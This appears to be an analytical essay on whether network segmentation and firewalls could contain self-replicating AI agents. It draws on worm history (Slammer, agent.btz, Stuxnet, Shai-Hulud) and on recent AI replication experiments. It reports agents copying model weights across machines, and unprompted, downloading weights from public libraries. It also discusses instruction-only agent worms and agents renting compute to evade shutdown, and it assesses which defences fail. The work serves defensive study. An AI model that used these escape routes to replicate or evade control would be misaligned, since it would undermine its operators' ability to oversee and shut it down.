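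If each agent meets five others per round, those rates give reproduction numbers from 2.0 to 4.2. Both the five contacts and the even mixing of agents in Zhang and colleagues' outbreak model are assumptions. In that model, the worm persists in 37 to 58 per cent of the population even if operators clean up half of all infected agents each round. With the same clean-up and the average success rate, it dies out if each agent meets only one other per round. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real use, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice odd requests.

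The experiment does not directly show whether network rules could have stopped this traffic, because all the agents ran on one physical machine and exchanged messages through a relay, with no firewall between them. In ordinary use, two agents in the same chat channel each connect to the chat service, not to each other, so microsegmentation between the example firm's 30 desktops would not stop messages between agents that meet in an outside channel. Blocking the chat service entirely at the firewall would stop the messages, but it would also prevent the agents from doing whatever the firm wanted them to do there. Filtering messages for known text would have the same problem as the ILOVEYOU filters, since the wording can change.

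A more promising rule would limit which agents may exchange messages. This segments contacts instead of machines, and it lowers the reproduction number in the same way. The chat service or the agent software would usually have to enforce the rule, because a network firewall detects only a connection to the service.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the defences available for OpenClaw agents, and looked for them in 82 configuration files that users had published.

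| Defence | Effect on the worm | Files that enabled it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway authentication, which controls who can connect to the agent | None, by the authors' analysis, because the worm arrives through a connection that has already passed the check | 51 |
| Limits on the commands an agent may run | Blocked the test task, but agents still passed the worm on | 3 |
| Sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer | Reduced success to zero | 0 |

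Written safety instructions helped only partly. The strictest set reduced success from 65 to 37 per cent in the four models tested.

The sandbox result counts against the claim that boundaries only delay the spread, because the sandbox stopped every attempt. But it surrounded the agent's tools, and it is also software that may have flaws. The published files may not represent private installations, but they suggest that many operators have thought about security but, in the words of Zhang and colleagues, "protect the wrong boundary".

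### How much a delay is worth

Defenders of segmentation can reply that each of these examples shows a missing control. In 2000 a mail server could have rejected the attachment type that ILOVEYOU used, whatever the subject line, and CERT/CC's advisory listed a filter that did this. Witty's victims could have installed the corrected software. AT&T could have found its second link, and OpenClaw users could have switched on the sandbox.

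All of this shows that none of these infections was inevitable, but it is easier to name the missing control after an attack than before one. Witty's victims had one day to install the patch, and Shannon and Moore considered them more careful than most users. People can explain any failure afterwards by saying that a control was missing. The sceptics' position has a similar weakness, since they can always say that a boundary that has held for ten years just hasn't failed yet. A more useful test compares how long a worm needs to cross a boundary with how long defenders need to find and remove the worm.

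The opening calculation assumed that nobody was looking for infections. If defenders use the delay to remove infections quickly enough to keep the reproduction number below 1, they can contain the spread. But the ILOVEYOU worm shows that they may waste the time. It spread through Asia while most Americans were asleep, which gave US agencies several hours' head start. A financial industry group warned its members at about 3 a.m. Eastern time. The FBI's infrastructure protection centre heard about the worm at 5:45 and spent two hours trying to confirm the report. Of 20 agencies, only 2 first learned of the worm from the government's incident response centre, while 12 learned from their users. The Customs Service received an early warning but did not share it with the rest of the Treasury.

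Shannon and Moore judged that the Witty worm spread far faster than people could intervene, so only defences already in place could have helped. The Toronto worm took five days to reach half its test network, which would leave much more time to intervene, unless better models shorten it. Palisade's and Anthropic's 2026 findings address that possibility.

The value of a delay also depends on how much data has to cross the boundary. Over a permitted path limited to 10 megabits per second, the 119 gigabytes of weights that Palisade's agents copied would take about 26 hours, while the 50 kilobytes that define an OpenClaw agent would take 0.04 seconds.

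## The case that worm history is a poor guide to AI agents

The arguments for and against segmentation both treat a self-copying AI agent as a kind of worm, a program that breaks into whatever machines it can reach. Some specialists doubt the comparison, for opposite reasons. Some expect AI copies to be easier to contain than worms, because a model is very large, needs uncommon hardware and creates conspicuous network traffic when it is copied. Others point out that an agent might not need to break through a boundary, since it could rent a computer or copy only its instructions.

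### How long a model takes to move

When Palisade published its replication experiments in May 2026, Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported outside experts' reactions. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that replicating a full language model was "not like copying a small worm across a network". The experts also expected moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network to generate a lot of suspicious traffic.

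Slammer, a worm that crossed the Internet within minutes in 2003, was 376 bytes long. The largest model that Palisade's agents copied is about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as large. The table shows how long each would take to send over a fast internal network and over a slow link, assuming no other traffic.

| What has to move | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
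|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | 0.3 thousandths of a second |
| Files that define an OpenClaw agent | 50 kilobytes | 0.4 thousandths of a second | 0.04 seconds |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 4 gigabytes | 32 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Model with 27 billion parameters | 27 gigabytes | 3.6 minutes | 6 hours |
| Palisade's largest model, 122 billion parameters | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 26 hours |

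Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights. The sizes of the two smaller models are estimates based on common levels of compression, with one byte per parameter for the 27-billion-parameter model and half a byte for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Networks send data in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes. Slammer fitted into one, so a firewall that let a single packet through let in the whole worm. Palisade's weights need about 80 million packets, so the transfer is large and slow enough for a firewall to detect and act on. If the example firm allowed each office desktop to send 1 gigabyte a day to other segments, copying the weights out of the office would take 119 days. A similar limit against ILOVEYOU had to be set at about 10 kilobytes, low enough to delay a lot of ordinary email.

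Even so, 26 hours is short compared with the 10 days that Air and colleagues cite as the median time for a company to detect an intrusion. Each replication in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, and one chain of three copies, running from Canada through the United States and Finland to India, finished in 2 hours 41 minutes. The weights also have to cross a slow boundary only once, because a copy running inside a segment can supply its neighbours at the speed of the internal network.

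A model's size therefore slows its spread much more across segment boundaries than within segments. This makes segmentation more valuable against weight copying than it was against Slammer, provided that the firewalls limit how much data is sent as well as where it goes. The lesson of Witty, that a worm can finish spreading before anyone reacts, doesn't carry over.

### Where a model can run

A worm like Slammer could run on any machine it could infect. Copied weights need a machine with suitable graphics processors, so the rough formula for the reproduction number needs another term:

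*R* = *n* × *g* × *v*

where *n* is the number of machines that a copy can reach, *g* is the share of them that can run the model, and *v* is the share of those that it can break into. Suppose a copy can reach 200 machines and break into one in ten. An ordinary worm would have a reproduction number of 20. If only 2 per cent of the machines can run the model, the number falls to 0.4 and the outbreak dies out. To get the same result against the ordinary worm, the defender would have to cut the number of reachable machines from 200 to 4.

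Air and colleagues accept that this is a serious constraint. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right processors. Their agents never had to search, because the prompt named the target.

Suitable processors are numerous in absolute terms. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most of them with enough memory to run the Toronto worm's model on their own. They divided about $472 billion of revenue by reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per processor. That calculation gives 12 to 19 million, so their range is slightly high, but the order of magnitude is right.

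These processors are also clustered. In an ordinary office *g* may be close to zero, while in a research cluster it may be close to 1, so an average describes neither. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine in organisations that work with AI. A 119-gigabyte transfer is therefore least likely to look suspicious on the networks with the most suitable hosts, and the experts' reassurance about traffic applies best to networks that could hardly host a model.

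The lesson about hubs is that a firm should put its strictest controls around the few machines that matter most to the spread, which in the example firm means its one suitable host.

The Toronto worm partly avoids this constraint because its copies share processors. Only 5 of the 33 machines in its test network represented hosts with suitable processors, but copies on the other machines could still attack by querying a model on an infected host. If that host goes offline, the worm redirects the queries to another. With this design, *g* no longer limits how many machines the worm can infect.

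The drawback is that most copies need a working connection for as long as they operate, because each new target requires hundreds of queries to the model. The Morris worm kept running at isolated sites because it needed nothing from outside. But if defenders isolated a segment full of Toronto worm copies but without a suitable processor, the copies could not work out any new attacks.

That follows from the worm's design, but no experiment has confirmed it. In the main trials, all the queries went to a pool of processors outside the test network, with no firewall in between. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists four measures that still break the worm's paths, all of them standard advice long before AI: segmentation, isolating infected machines, revoking stolen credentials and patching.

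### Smaller models and public downloads

The size and hardware needs of AI models protect against replication only while the models that can replicate are large. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that smaller models may soon be able to replicate too. They tested models on cheap Internet-connected devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, could complete the whole sequence. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

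The tests were easier than a real attack. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the experimenters had removed some security steps. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model, with 8 billion parameters, to eight machines on an isolated network. Model size will stop protecting ordinary networks when a model small enough to spread can do the work that GLM-5.2, a large model, did in these tests.

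The same researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model on fifteen Android television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and a price of $55. They divided the model by hand so that each box handled two of its layers. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that rate, planning an attack on one new device would take about four and a half days if it required 150,000 tokens. That token count is only illustrative, but the result fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a replicator might take days to double.

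A large population of these devices would still have little computing power. Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked devices), had more than two million devices at its peak, many of them television boxes. The researchers estimate that the same number of devices running AI models would have about as much capacity as 40 high-end data-centre processors, according to 华尔街见闻. But the population would be hard to get rid of. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

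This scenario makes worm history more relevant. Ordinary malware such as Kimwolf can already reach millions of poorly secured household devices, and a model small enough to run on them would compete for the same machines. Segmentation would also help in a new way. Every token has to pass through all fifteen boxes, so a home router that blocked traffic between devices would prevent them from running the model together.

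Public downloads weaken the protection even if models don't improve. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent installed the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the machine it was already on, though nobody had suggested this. Zhou and Freeman also mention this option for an AI worm.

When an agent does this, a firewall between the infected machine and its target has only a small program and some instructions to inspect. The 119 gigabytes arrive from a well-known website over a permitted path, so a limit on traffic between segments would not affect the download.

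As with ILOVEYOU, a network boundary does not stop what it was set up to let in. But blocking model downloads would disrupt much less work than blocking email did. Few office workers need to download language models, so the example firm could block the public model libraries for everyone except the people who maintain its graphics machine. A company that develops AI software would find that harder, though it could keep approved models on an internal server and block the rest.

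### Closed models have to get out first

The weights of closed models such as Claude and GPT stay with the developer, so an agent built on one of them could fully control an office desktop and still find no weights there to copy. It would first have to get into the developer's network, reach the servers that hold the weights, and send the file out.

The developer is better placed than most organisations that have had to defend themselves against worms, and its situation is probably the best case for segmentation in the debate. It knows exactly which file must not leave, and the answers it normally sends to customers are tiny by comparison. A closed model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up a terabyte and need more than nine days to leave over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second.

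A single failure of the developer's boundary may also be enough to let an outbreak of that model begin. After that, the boundary has no effect on the reproduction number, and the developer can't recall weights that someone holds outside its network. The sceptics' points about forgotten links and flawed firewalls apply to AI companies as much as to AT&T, and the developer has to secure every path out of its network for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

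An open-weight model doesn't face this barrier, because its developer has already published the file. Anyone can run it outside the developer's network. Guan and colleagues point out that refusing service or limiting the rate of requests would then be useless, because the developer receives none. Air and colleagues add that users can remove an open-weight model's safety training by training it further.

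Closed models can still start a chain of copies by installing an open-weight model, as they did at Palisade. This is a weaker form of replication than the headlines suggested. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at the task than the open-weight model it installed, but its skill helps only with the first copy. The installed model has to make the later copies, so whether the chain continues depends on that model's abilities.

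Running a stolen model would be another obstacle. Watkins told Live Science that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest, could not currently replicate itself because of the resources it needs. Air and colleagues agree that the strongest models may need specialised equipment, but they do not think this barrier is fixed. An agent might train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or switch to a different model.

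### Agents that rent their computers

A worm breaks into the computers it uses. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a threat called rogue replication, in which AI agents buy or rent theirs instead. Air and colleagues summarise the threat as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, whose group later became METR, had earlier defined autonomous replication as a combination of acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new problems.

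An agent can spread by renting computing power from a hosting company, which sells to anyone who can pay. Firewalls do little to stop this because the agent is a customer, and patching doesn't help because the agent doesn't need to exploit a flaw. The hosting company's identity and payment checks partly serve the purpose that a firewall serves in an ordinary network.

Guan and colleagues emphasise that their worm runs on stolen computing power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. An agent that rents computing power has to pay for every copy, so money limits its growth. By Air and colleagues' figures, one processor that could run the smaller models in their tests costs $1 to $2 an hour, and the two more powerful processors that the largest model needs cost $5 to $8.

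The epidemic threshold still applies, but it now depends on the agent's income, its rent and how quickly its account is closed. Suppose an agent pays $36 a day in rent, earns $48 a day, and must pay a week's rent in advance to start another copy. It saves $12 a day and needs 21 days to raise the $252. If hosting companies take 14 days on average to find such an agent and close its account, each agent starts 0.67 others and the population shrinks. If they take 30 days, each starts 1.4 and the population grows. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that an agent can earn a reliable income this way. The example still shows why a fast response matters, as it does for worms, although hosting companies and banks would have to provide it.

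A firm's own segmentation affects this threat only when an agent that started inside the firm tries to rent a server outside, because the agent needs a permitted path to the hosting company. After the agent has left, the firm's boundaries protect the firm from it as they would from any other intruder, but they don't reduce the number of copies elsewhere.

### Agents that copy only their instructions

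Size and hardware offer no protection against instruction copying, which the LessWrong essay on OpenClaw agents describes. The agent's files are about 130 times the size of Slammer, but both cross a network in a fraction of a second, and the copy needs no special processor.

The remaining protection is that an instruction-only agent depends on the company that runs its model. If the provider can recognise the agent, it can cut off the copies in every organisation at once. No defender in 1988 or 2003 could do that to a worm, which would keep running even if its author lost interest or went to prison.

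Recognising the agent is the difficult part, because a rogue copy looks to a provider like any other paying customer with an automated program, and the text that defines it can change. The essay predicts that copies will edit their own files and that the versions that spread best will become more common. A filter for known text would then miss them, just as filters for the ILOVEYOU worm missed its new versions. No model provider could cut off an agent that moved to an open-weight model on rented hardware.

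Inside a firm, the most useful rule limits which machines may contact model providers. In the example firm, it could confine instruction-only agents to the few desktops whose users have a reason to run them. Like other permitted paths, this one will probably extend to more machines as more employees want their own agents.

Disconnecting an infected office from the Internet would stop every instruction-only agent inside, unless the office ran a model the agents could use, whereas the 1988 worm kept running after a disconnection. The agents' files would still be on the disks, so someone would have to find and delete them before reconnecting, or the agents could resume.

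## How worms crossed firewalls and air gaps

A worm can get past a firewall by exploiting a flaw in it, as Witty did, or go around the boundary through a permitted path or a forgotten connection. If most worms exploited firewall flaws, an AI agent that was good at finding flaws would threaten every firewall it could reach. Going around takes less skill, and the defence against it depends on knowing about every connection and controlling what passes through it.

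In four well-known cases since 2003, the worm bypassed the firewall or air gap by another path. The cases differ mainly in how hard it would have been to close that path. It would have been easy at an American nuclear plant, but it is almost prohibitively difficult for companies that build software from public code libraries.

### A consultant's line into a nuclear plant

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm infected the computer network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The plant's network was linked to its owner's corporate network, which had a firewall facing the outside world. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Information Notice 2003-14 (NRC, 2003) reports that this firewall already blocked the one kind of traffic Slammer used to spread.

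Slammer infected a server at a consultant's company, then entered the corporate network through a T1 line, a leased digital telephone line. The consultant used the line to provide software that ran on one of the corporate servers. The line joined the corporate network behind the firewall, so no firewall rule applied to its traffic. The worm spread among vulnerable servers on that network and then into the plant, because there was no second firewall between the corporate network and the plant.

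The worm's traffic overloaded the plant's network. At 4:50 that afternoon, the operators lost the display of the reactor's main safety readings for almost five hours. The plant's process computer failed at 5:13 and stayed down for more than six hours. The NRC judged that these losses burdened the operators but did not affect the plant's control and protection functions. The reactor was already shut down.

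OODA Loop (2003), a security news site, quotes the commission's rule that safety-related systems must be isolated or able only to send data. That inner boundary was intact, but it is unclear whether Slammer tested it, because the worm could infect only machines running a particular Microsoft database program and the safety systems may not have run it.

Closing the path would have taken little effort. The company could have kept the consultant's line but connected it outside the firewall, which NRC concluded would have prevented the infection of the corporate network. A firewall with the same rule between the corporate and plant networks would have protected the plant. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw more than six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers had not heard of it.

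This supports the advocates' view that segmentation is the remedy, but also the sceptics' doubt that people will apply it. In February 2002 the NRC ordered plant owners to deal with outside connections that bypass their defences. The company's information technology staff handled the order without telling the plant's computer engineers, and the line was still there eleven months later. Davis-Besse began requiring its network staff to document every external connection only after the infection.

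A T1 line carries about 1.5 megabits per second. Slammer would have crossed it in two thousandths of a second, while the weights of Palisade's largest model would have taken a week. Modern connections are usually far faster.

### Thumb drives on classified networks

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency found a worm called agent.btz on two military networks, one for secret and one for top-secret information. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) explains that an air gap typically separates such networks from the Internet. People carried data across the gap on USB drives, and the worm travelled with it. An infected computer copied the worm to any USB drive plugged into it, and the drive infected the next computer.

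Nobody has established how the worm first got in. Lynn (2010), then US deputy defense secretary, gave the official version in *Defending a New Domain*. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. *Lynn*, a Defense Department news report (Garamone, 2010), adds that the person was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one. The officials who spoke to Nakashima thought that somebody in Afghanistan had probably used a drive in an Internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the first. Some officers who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that they doubted a foreign government was behind it (*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, Shachtman, 2010). All these versions agree that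 an authorised user brought the worm in on a removable drive.

The attack needed little skill. Agent.btz was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had rated very low risk in 2007, and Lynn conceded to Shachtman that it was not the most capable threat. The military still took nearly 14 months to remove it. The head of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

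The air gap seems to have been better at blocking communication out than at keeping the worm from getting in. To steal documents, agent.btz had to contact a controlling computer on the Internet, and its attempts to do so exposed it. Officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that it ever got through or that any secrets reached an enemy, but an officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the worm had taken or whether any had got out. Shachtman also notes that the two networks were barely connected to the public Internet, which would have made the worm very hard to control from outside.

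Closing this path was more disruptive than at Davis-Besse, because troops needed the drives to collect combat imagery and share reports. The Pentagon banned the drives from November 2008 to February 2010, and officers in the field objected. New infections declined in early 2009, but the military was also cleaning machines at the time, so the decline cannot be attributed to the ban alone. Turning off the Windows feature that automatically ran programs from a newly inserted drive would have stopped this worm and let troops keep their drives, but it would not have stopped a worm with another way of getting from the drive to the computer.

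Lynn, who was making the case for a new military command, concluded that the United States could not "retreat behind a Maginot Line of firewalls" and argued for also hunting intruders inside military networks. The conclusion is reasonable, but agent.btz is odd evidence for it, since the worm crossed no firewall on its way into the classified networks.

A USB stick removes most of the protection that a model's size provides against AI replication. An ordinary 128-gigabyte stick can hold Palisade's largest model, and the transfer doesn't pass through a firewall that could detect it. The copy would still need suitable processors at its destination.

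### Stuxnet's route to its target

Agent.btz may have reached the classified networks by accident. Stuxnet's makers intended to cross an air gap, and they used people who were already allowed to cross it.

Stuxnet was a worm for sabotaging machinery. Its target was almost certainly the plant at Natanz in Iran, where Siemens industrial controllers ran thousands of centrifuges to enrich uranium. Engineers program such controllers from Windows computers, which, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, often have no connection to the Internet or even to the site's own network. Symantec speculated, based on what the worm could do, that it was meant to spread through a local network first and then reach these computers on a removable drive.

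*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two main versions of Stuxnet. Someone submitted the early one to a public malware-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company recognised it for about six years. It could barely spread, because someone had to install it on the right computer or pass on a USB stick with an infected configuration file, which the recipient then had to open in Siemens's engineering software. The later version, from 2009, could copy itself across a local network and onto USB sticks, and could infect computers without the Siemens software. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, infers that the attackers made the program self-replicating because they had lost direct access to the people who serviced the plant.

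Every copy of the later version of Stuxnet carried a list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and used these lists to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected one organisation three times between June 2009 and May 2010, and another twice. At a third, someone plugged the same USB stick into three computers in one day. Symantec did not name the organisations. Kaspersky, a rival security company, reports in *Stuxnet* that its researchers spent about two years analysing some 2,000 files to identify them.

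USB sticks may not explain all ten initial infections. In the fastest case, only 12 hours passed between the program's creation and the first infection, which is very little time to prepare a stick and get it to someone in Iran. The attackers may have used email or an existing foothold instead. But Symantec warns that a wrong clock setting could have distorted any of its timings, and the median delay was 26 days, which is ample time for a courier.

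Langner calls infection through contractors the "royal road" to well-defended targets. The contractors at Natanz had weaker security than the plant and legitimate access to it. They carried their laptops and USB sticks inside and connected them to the most critical systems, so the attackers could avoid "crawling through fifteen firewalls, three data diodes, and an intrusion detection system". Langner infers the last step into the plant from how the program worked and how such plants operate, since nobody has published a record of the visit on which the worm arrived.

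Stuxnet spread far beyond Iran through the same habits. By the end of September 2010 Symantec had detected about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. The worm could spread only between computers on the same local network or between people who exchanged files, and it never searched the Internet for victims. The 12,000 traced infections included 1,800 network names, which Symantec attributed to contact between partner organisations.

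Langner suggests that contractors took Stuxnet to their other clients, whose other contractors carried it further, and that it reached distant offices when some of them connected through virtual private networks, which extend a private network across the Internet. Symantec's data fit this explanation well. All the infections it traced began at the five organisations, so the worldwide spread can be explained without an escape from the plant. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller and later went online. He argues that an infected controller could not infect a laptop because it held only the sabotage code.

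Symantec traced 69 per cent of the 12,000 infections to a single starting infection in March 2010. In May the attackers infected the same organisation with an almost identical version, which spread much less. Symantec suggests that the March copy may have landed in a department with looser security, or that the small number of recovered samples distorts the picture. The March version also had a seven-week head start. If looser security explains the difference, which part of an organisation a worm enters can affect its spread more than how well it is written.

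It is harder to say what Stuxnet achieved at Natanz. Langner estimates that it set the Iranian programme back by two years, but acknowledges that nobody knows how many controllers it infected and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports that the plant's output of enriched uranium rose significantly in the winter of 2009 to 2010, although the centrifuges were producing far less than their design allowed. Up to ten per cent of the centrifuges also broke down each year in normal use, which makes sabotage hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. The public evidence that the worm reached its target is therefore indirect, though convincing. There is firmer evidence that it reached control systems elsewhere, since Siemens knew of at least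 22 sites where they were infected.

Iran cut the worm's connections to the attackers' servers in August 2010. The attackers could no longer monitor or change the campaign, but the copies already in place kept running because each contained everything it needed for the sabotage.

### A plant that followed the rules

Natanz may have had poor security, so Byres, Ginter and Langill (2011) asked in *How Stuxnet Spreads* whether a well-run plant would have fared better. They imagined a site that followed all of Siemens's guidance for high-security plants. Its networks were divided into four zones: the company's offices, production management, a perimeter zone of servers that pass information between the offices and the plant, and the control zone. Firewalls between the zones blocked all traffic that was not specifically allowed. The office and perimeter computers had all available patches, and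 every zone had antivirus software.

In the study's main scenario, an employee returns from a contractor's premises with an infected USB stick and plugs it into an office computer. The worm spreads through a shared folder to the computer of a colleague who manages the plant's data archive, because the two use the folder to exchange large files. The colleague connects to the archive server in the perimeter zone for work, and the worm spreads there too. The archive server is allowed to collect data from the control zone, and the worm uses that connection to enter it. The worm never has to defeat a firewall, because it travels over connections that people need for their work. The study lists several alternatives for every step.

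The authors conclude that complete prevention is probably impossible and that assuming an air gap is unrealistic, because a plant cannot operate without exchanging information. Some of their assumptions favour the worm. They set the scenario in May 2010, when no antivirus product could detect Stuxnet and several of the flaws it used had no patches, and they assume that a saboteur hands over the first USB stick. However, they believed that most real plants were much less secure than the imaginary one. The authors show that a route existed but do not estimate how likely the worm was to complete it.

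The number of paths across each boundary affects the worm's chance of reaching the controllers. Suppose three boundaries separate the offices from the controllers, and each path across a boundary gives the worm an independent 20 per cent chance of getting through.

| Open paths at each boundary | Chance of crossing one boundary | Chance of crossing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 36% | 4.7% |
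| 4 | 59% | 21% |
| 5 | 67% | 30% |

With one path at each of three boundaries, the worm reaches the controllers less than 1 per cent of the time. With five paths at each, it reaches them 30 per cent of the time. Many companies reacted to Stuxnet by banning USB sticks, which in this example would remove one path in five and lower the risk only to 21 per cent. Byres and colleagues warn that an engineer who needs diagnostic data from a broken device, but is not allowed to use a stick, might connect a laptop instead, which is more dangerous.

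The figures in the table are too optimistic if one trick works at several boundaries. In the Siemens design, the same type of traffic passed through more than one firewall. Byres and colleagues quote British guidance that any type of traffic allowed between the plant and the perimeter zone should be barred between the perimeter zone and the offices. Under this rule, a worm like Slammer, which had only one way to spread, would almost certainly fail. Byres and colleagues doubt that the rule would have stopped Stuxnet, which had at least seven ways.

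They still judged that dividing Iranian networks properly would have significantly reduced the number of infected computers there, which they put at 60,000. They also argued that infections elsewhere matter much less if the worm cannot reach the controllers, so a plant should put its greatest effort into blocking that last step. These are untested estimates by people in the security business, but they agree with the usual mathematics of outbreaks.

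Langner is less hopeful. He calls segregation good in itself but insufficient, and he harshly criticises experts who recommended air gaps in response to Stuxnet, which had shown how to cross one. A contractor who plugs a laptop into a control cabinet has already bypassed every firewall. The plant could require visitors to use its own laptops, kept on site, but it would still have to accept the contractors' engineering files, and no scanner in 2009 could have recognised the worm in them. Iran could have reduced this risk, but a plant that depends on outside specialists cannot eliminate it.

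### A worm in a public code library

Programmers usually build programs partly from ready-made components called packages, and npm is the largest library of packages for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's computer for passwords and access keys, then used them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. On 16 September, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike that were briefly infected. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the number at over 500.

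The worm got through company firewalls because they allow downloads from npm, which developers need every day. npm accepted the infected versions because they were uploaded with the real developer's credentials. NotPetya entered companies in a similar way in 2017, through the update channel of an accounting program, but it did not use its victims to publish more infected software.

Internal segmentation is less effective against such a worm because the worm doesn't have to move between neighbouring machines. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports the experience of Sygnia, a company that helps organisations recover from attacks. A single machine that builds software may hold keys to a company's source code, cloud services and live systems. Whoever has the keys can reach all of these from anywhere, without crossing the internal network between them.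 Some of Sygnia's clients also used their own infected packages internally, so they risked restarting the outbreak when they restored a cleaned system.

The reproduction number of a package worm has different ingredients from that of a network worm:

*R* = *m* × *s* × *k*

where *m* is the number of machines that install an infected package before someone removes it, *s* is the share of those machines that hold keys for publishing, and *k* is the number of further packages that those keys can infect. Suppose 2,000 machines install the package, one in a thousand has usable keys, and each set of keys opens three more packages. Then *R* is 6. If the library removes the package in a tenth of the time and only 200 machines install it, *R* falls to 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they show what defenders can change. They can remove packages sooner, keep publishing keys off most machines or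 limit what each key can do. The layout of the victim's network does not appear in the formula.

Most of CISA's advice followed the same logic. It told organisations to use package versions released before 16 September, replace all developers' credentials and require phishing-resistant logins. Only a small part concerned network traffic, such as blocking a website to which the worm sent stolen keys. The worm also posted the keys on GitHub, where many developers store their code and which few software companies could block. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks, records that npm responded with stricter publishing rules, including mandatory two-factor authentication.

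Despite these changes, a successor called ChainDrop spread in August 2026 through compromised GitHub accounts belonging to popular packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* appeared on the same day with very different counts. The two billion installs measure how widely the packages are used, not how many machines the worm infected. In September 2026 a known version of Shai-Hulud reappeared in four package releases after 111 days, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026). In October the security blogger Rod Trent wrote in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) that such worms had gone from novel to ordinary within the year.

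A company could close this path by refusing all new packages, but it would then miss security fixes. A compromise is to wait a few days before accepting a new version, in the hope that someone else finds any problems first. This works only if others install new versions promptly.

Shai-Hulud may be the most relevant of the four cases to AI agents. A coding agent commonly has access to a developer's files and keys, and the instructions that define it are small enough to travel inside a software package. There is no public case of an agent spreading this way on its own initiative. If one did, a firewall would have as little basis for blocking it as it had for blocking Shai-Hulud.

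### The crossings compared

| Case | Intended boundary | Path taken | Consequence | What would have closed the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer at Davis-Besse, 2003 | Corporate firewall that blocked the worm's traffic | Consultant's line connected behind the firewall | Loss of safety display and process computer for about five and six hours; control and protection unaffected | Connecting the line outside the firewall |
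| Agent.btz, 2008 | Air gap around classified military networks | USB sticks carried by authorised users | Nearly 14 months of cleaning; no evidence that secrets reached an enemy | Banning the sticks, or stopping programs from starting automatically |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | Air gap and firewalls around industrial controllers | Most likely contractors' laptops, USB sticks and engineering files | About 100,000 infected computers; uncertain damage at Natanz | Nothing complete; strict control of visitors' equipment and files would have narrowed it |
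| Shai-Hulud and successors, 2025–2026 | Company firewalls and the library's login checks | Trusted packages, published with stolen keys | Hundreds of infected packages in each of the two largest outbreaks | Fewer and weaker publishing keys, stronger logins, delayed updates |

None of these worms broke the device or rule meant to stop it. The previously unknown flaws that Stuxnet exploited were in the computers on either side of the boundaries. Witty is the clear exception among the worms discussed so far.

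The table contains only failures that became famous, so it cannot show how often boundaries fail. A firewall that blocks a worm leaves at most a log entry that nobody publishes. Lynn told an audience in 2010 that perimeter defences and good computer hygiene stop about 80 per cent of threats, but Garamone's report of his remarks does not explain the figure. If a thousand worms had reached military and industrial boundaries, defences that stopped 80 per cent would have let 200 through, and defences that stopped 99 per cent would have let ten through. Either number is more than enough to supply four famous cases. The successes in this history are on record mostly by chance, because investigators were writing about a failure nearby. One example is the classified systems that the Morris worm never reached.

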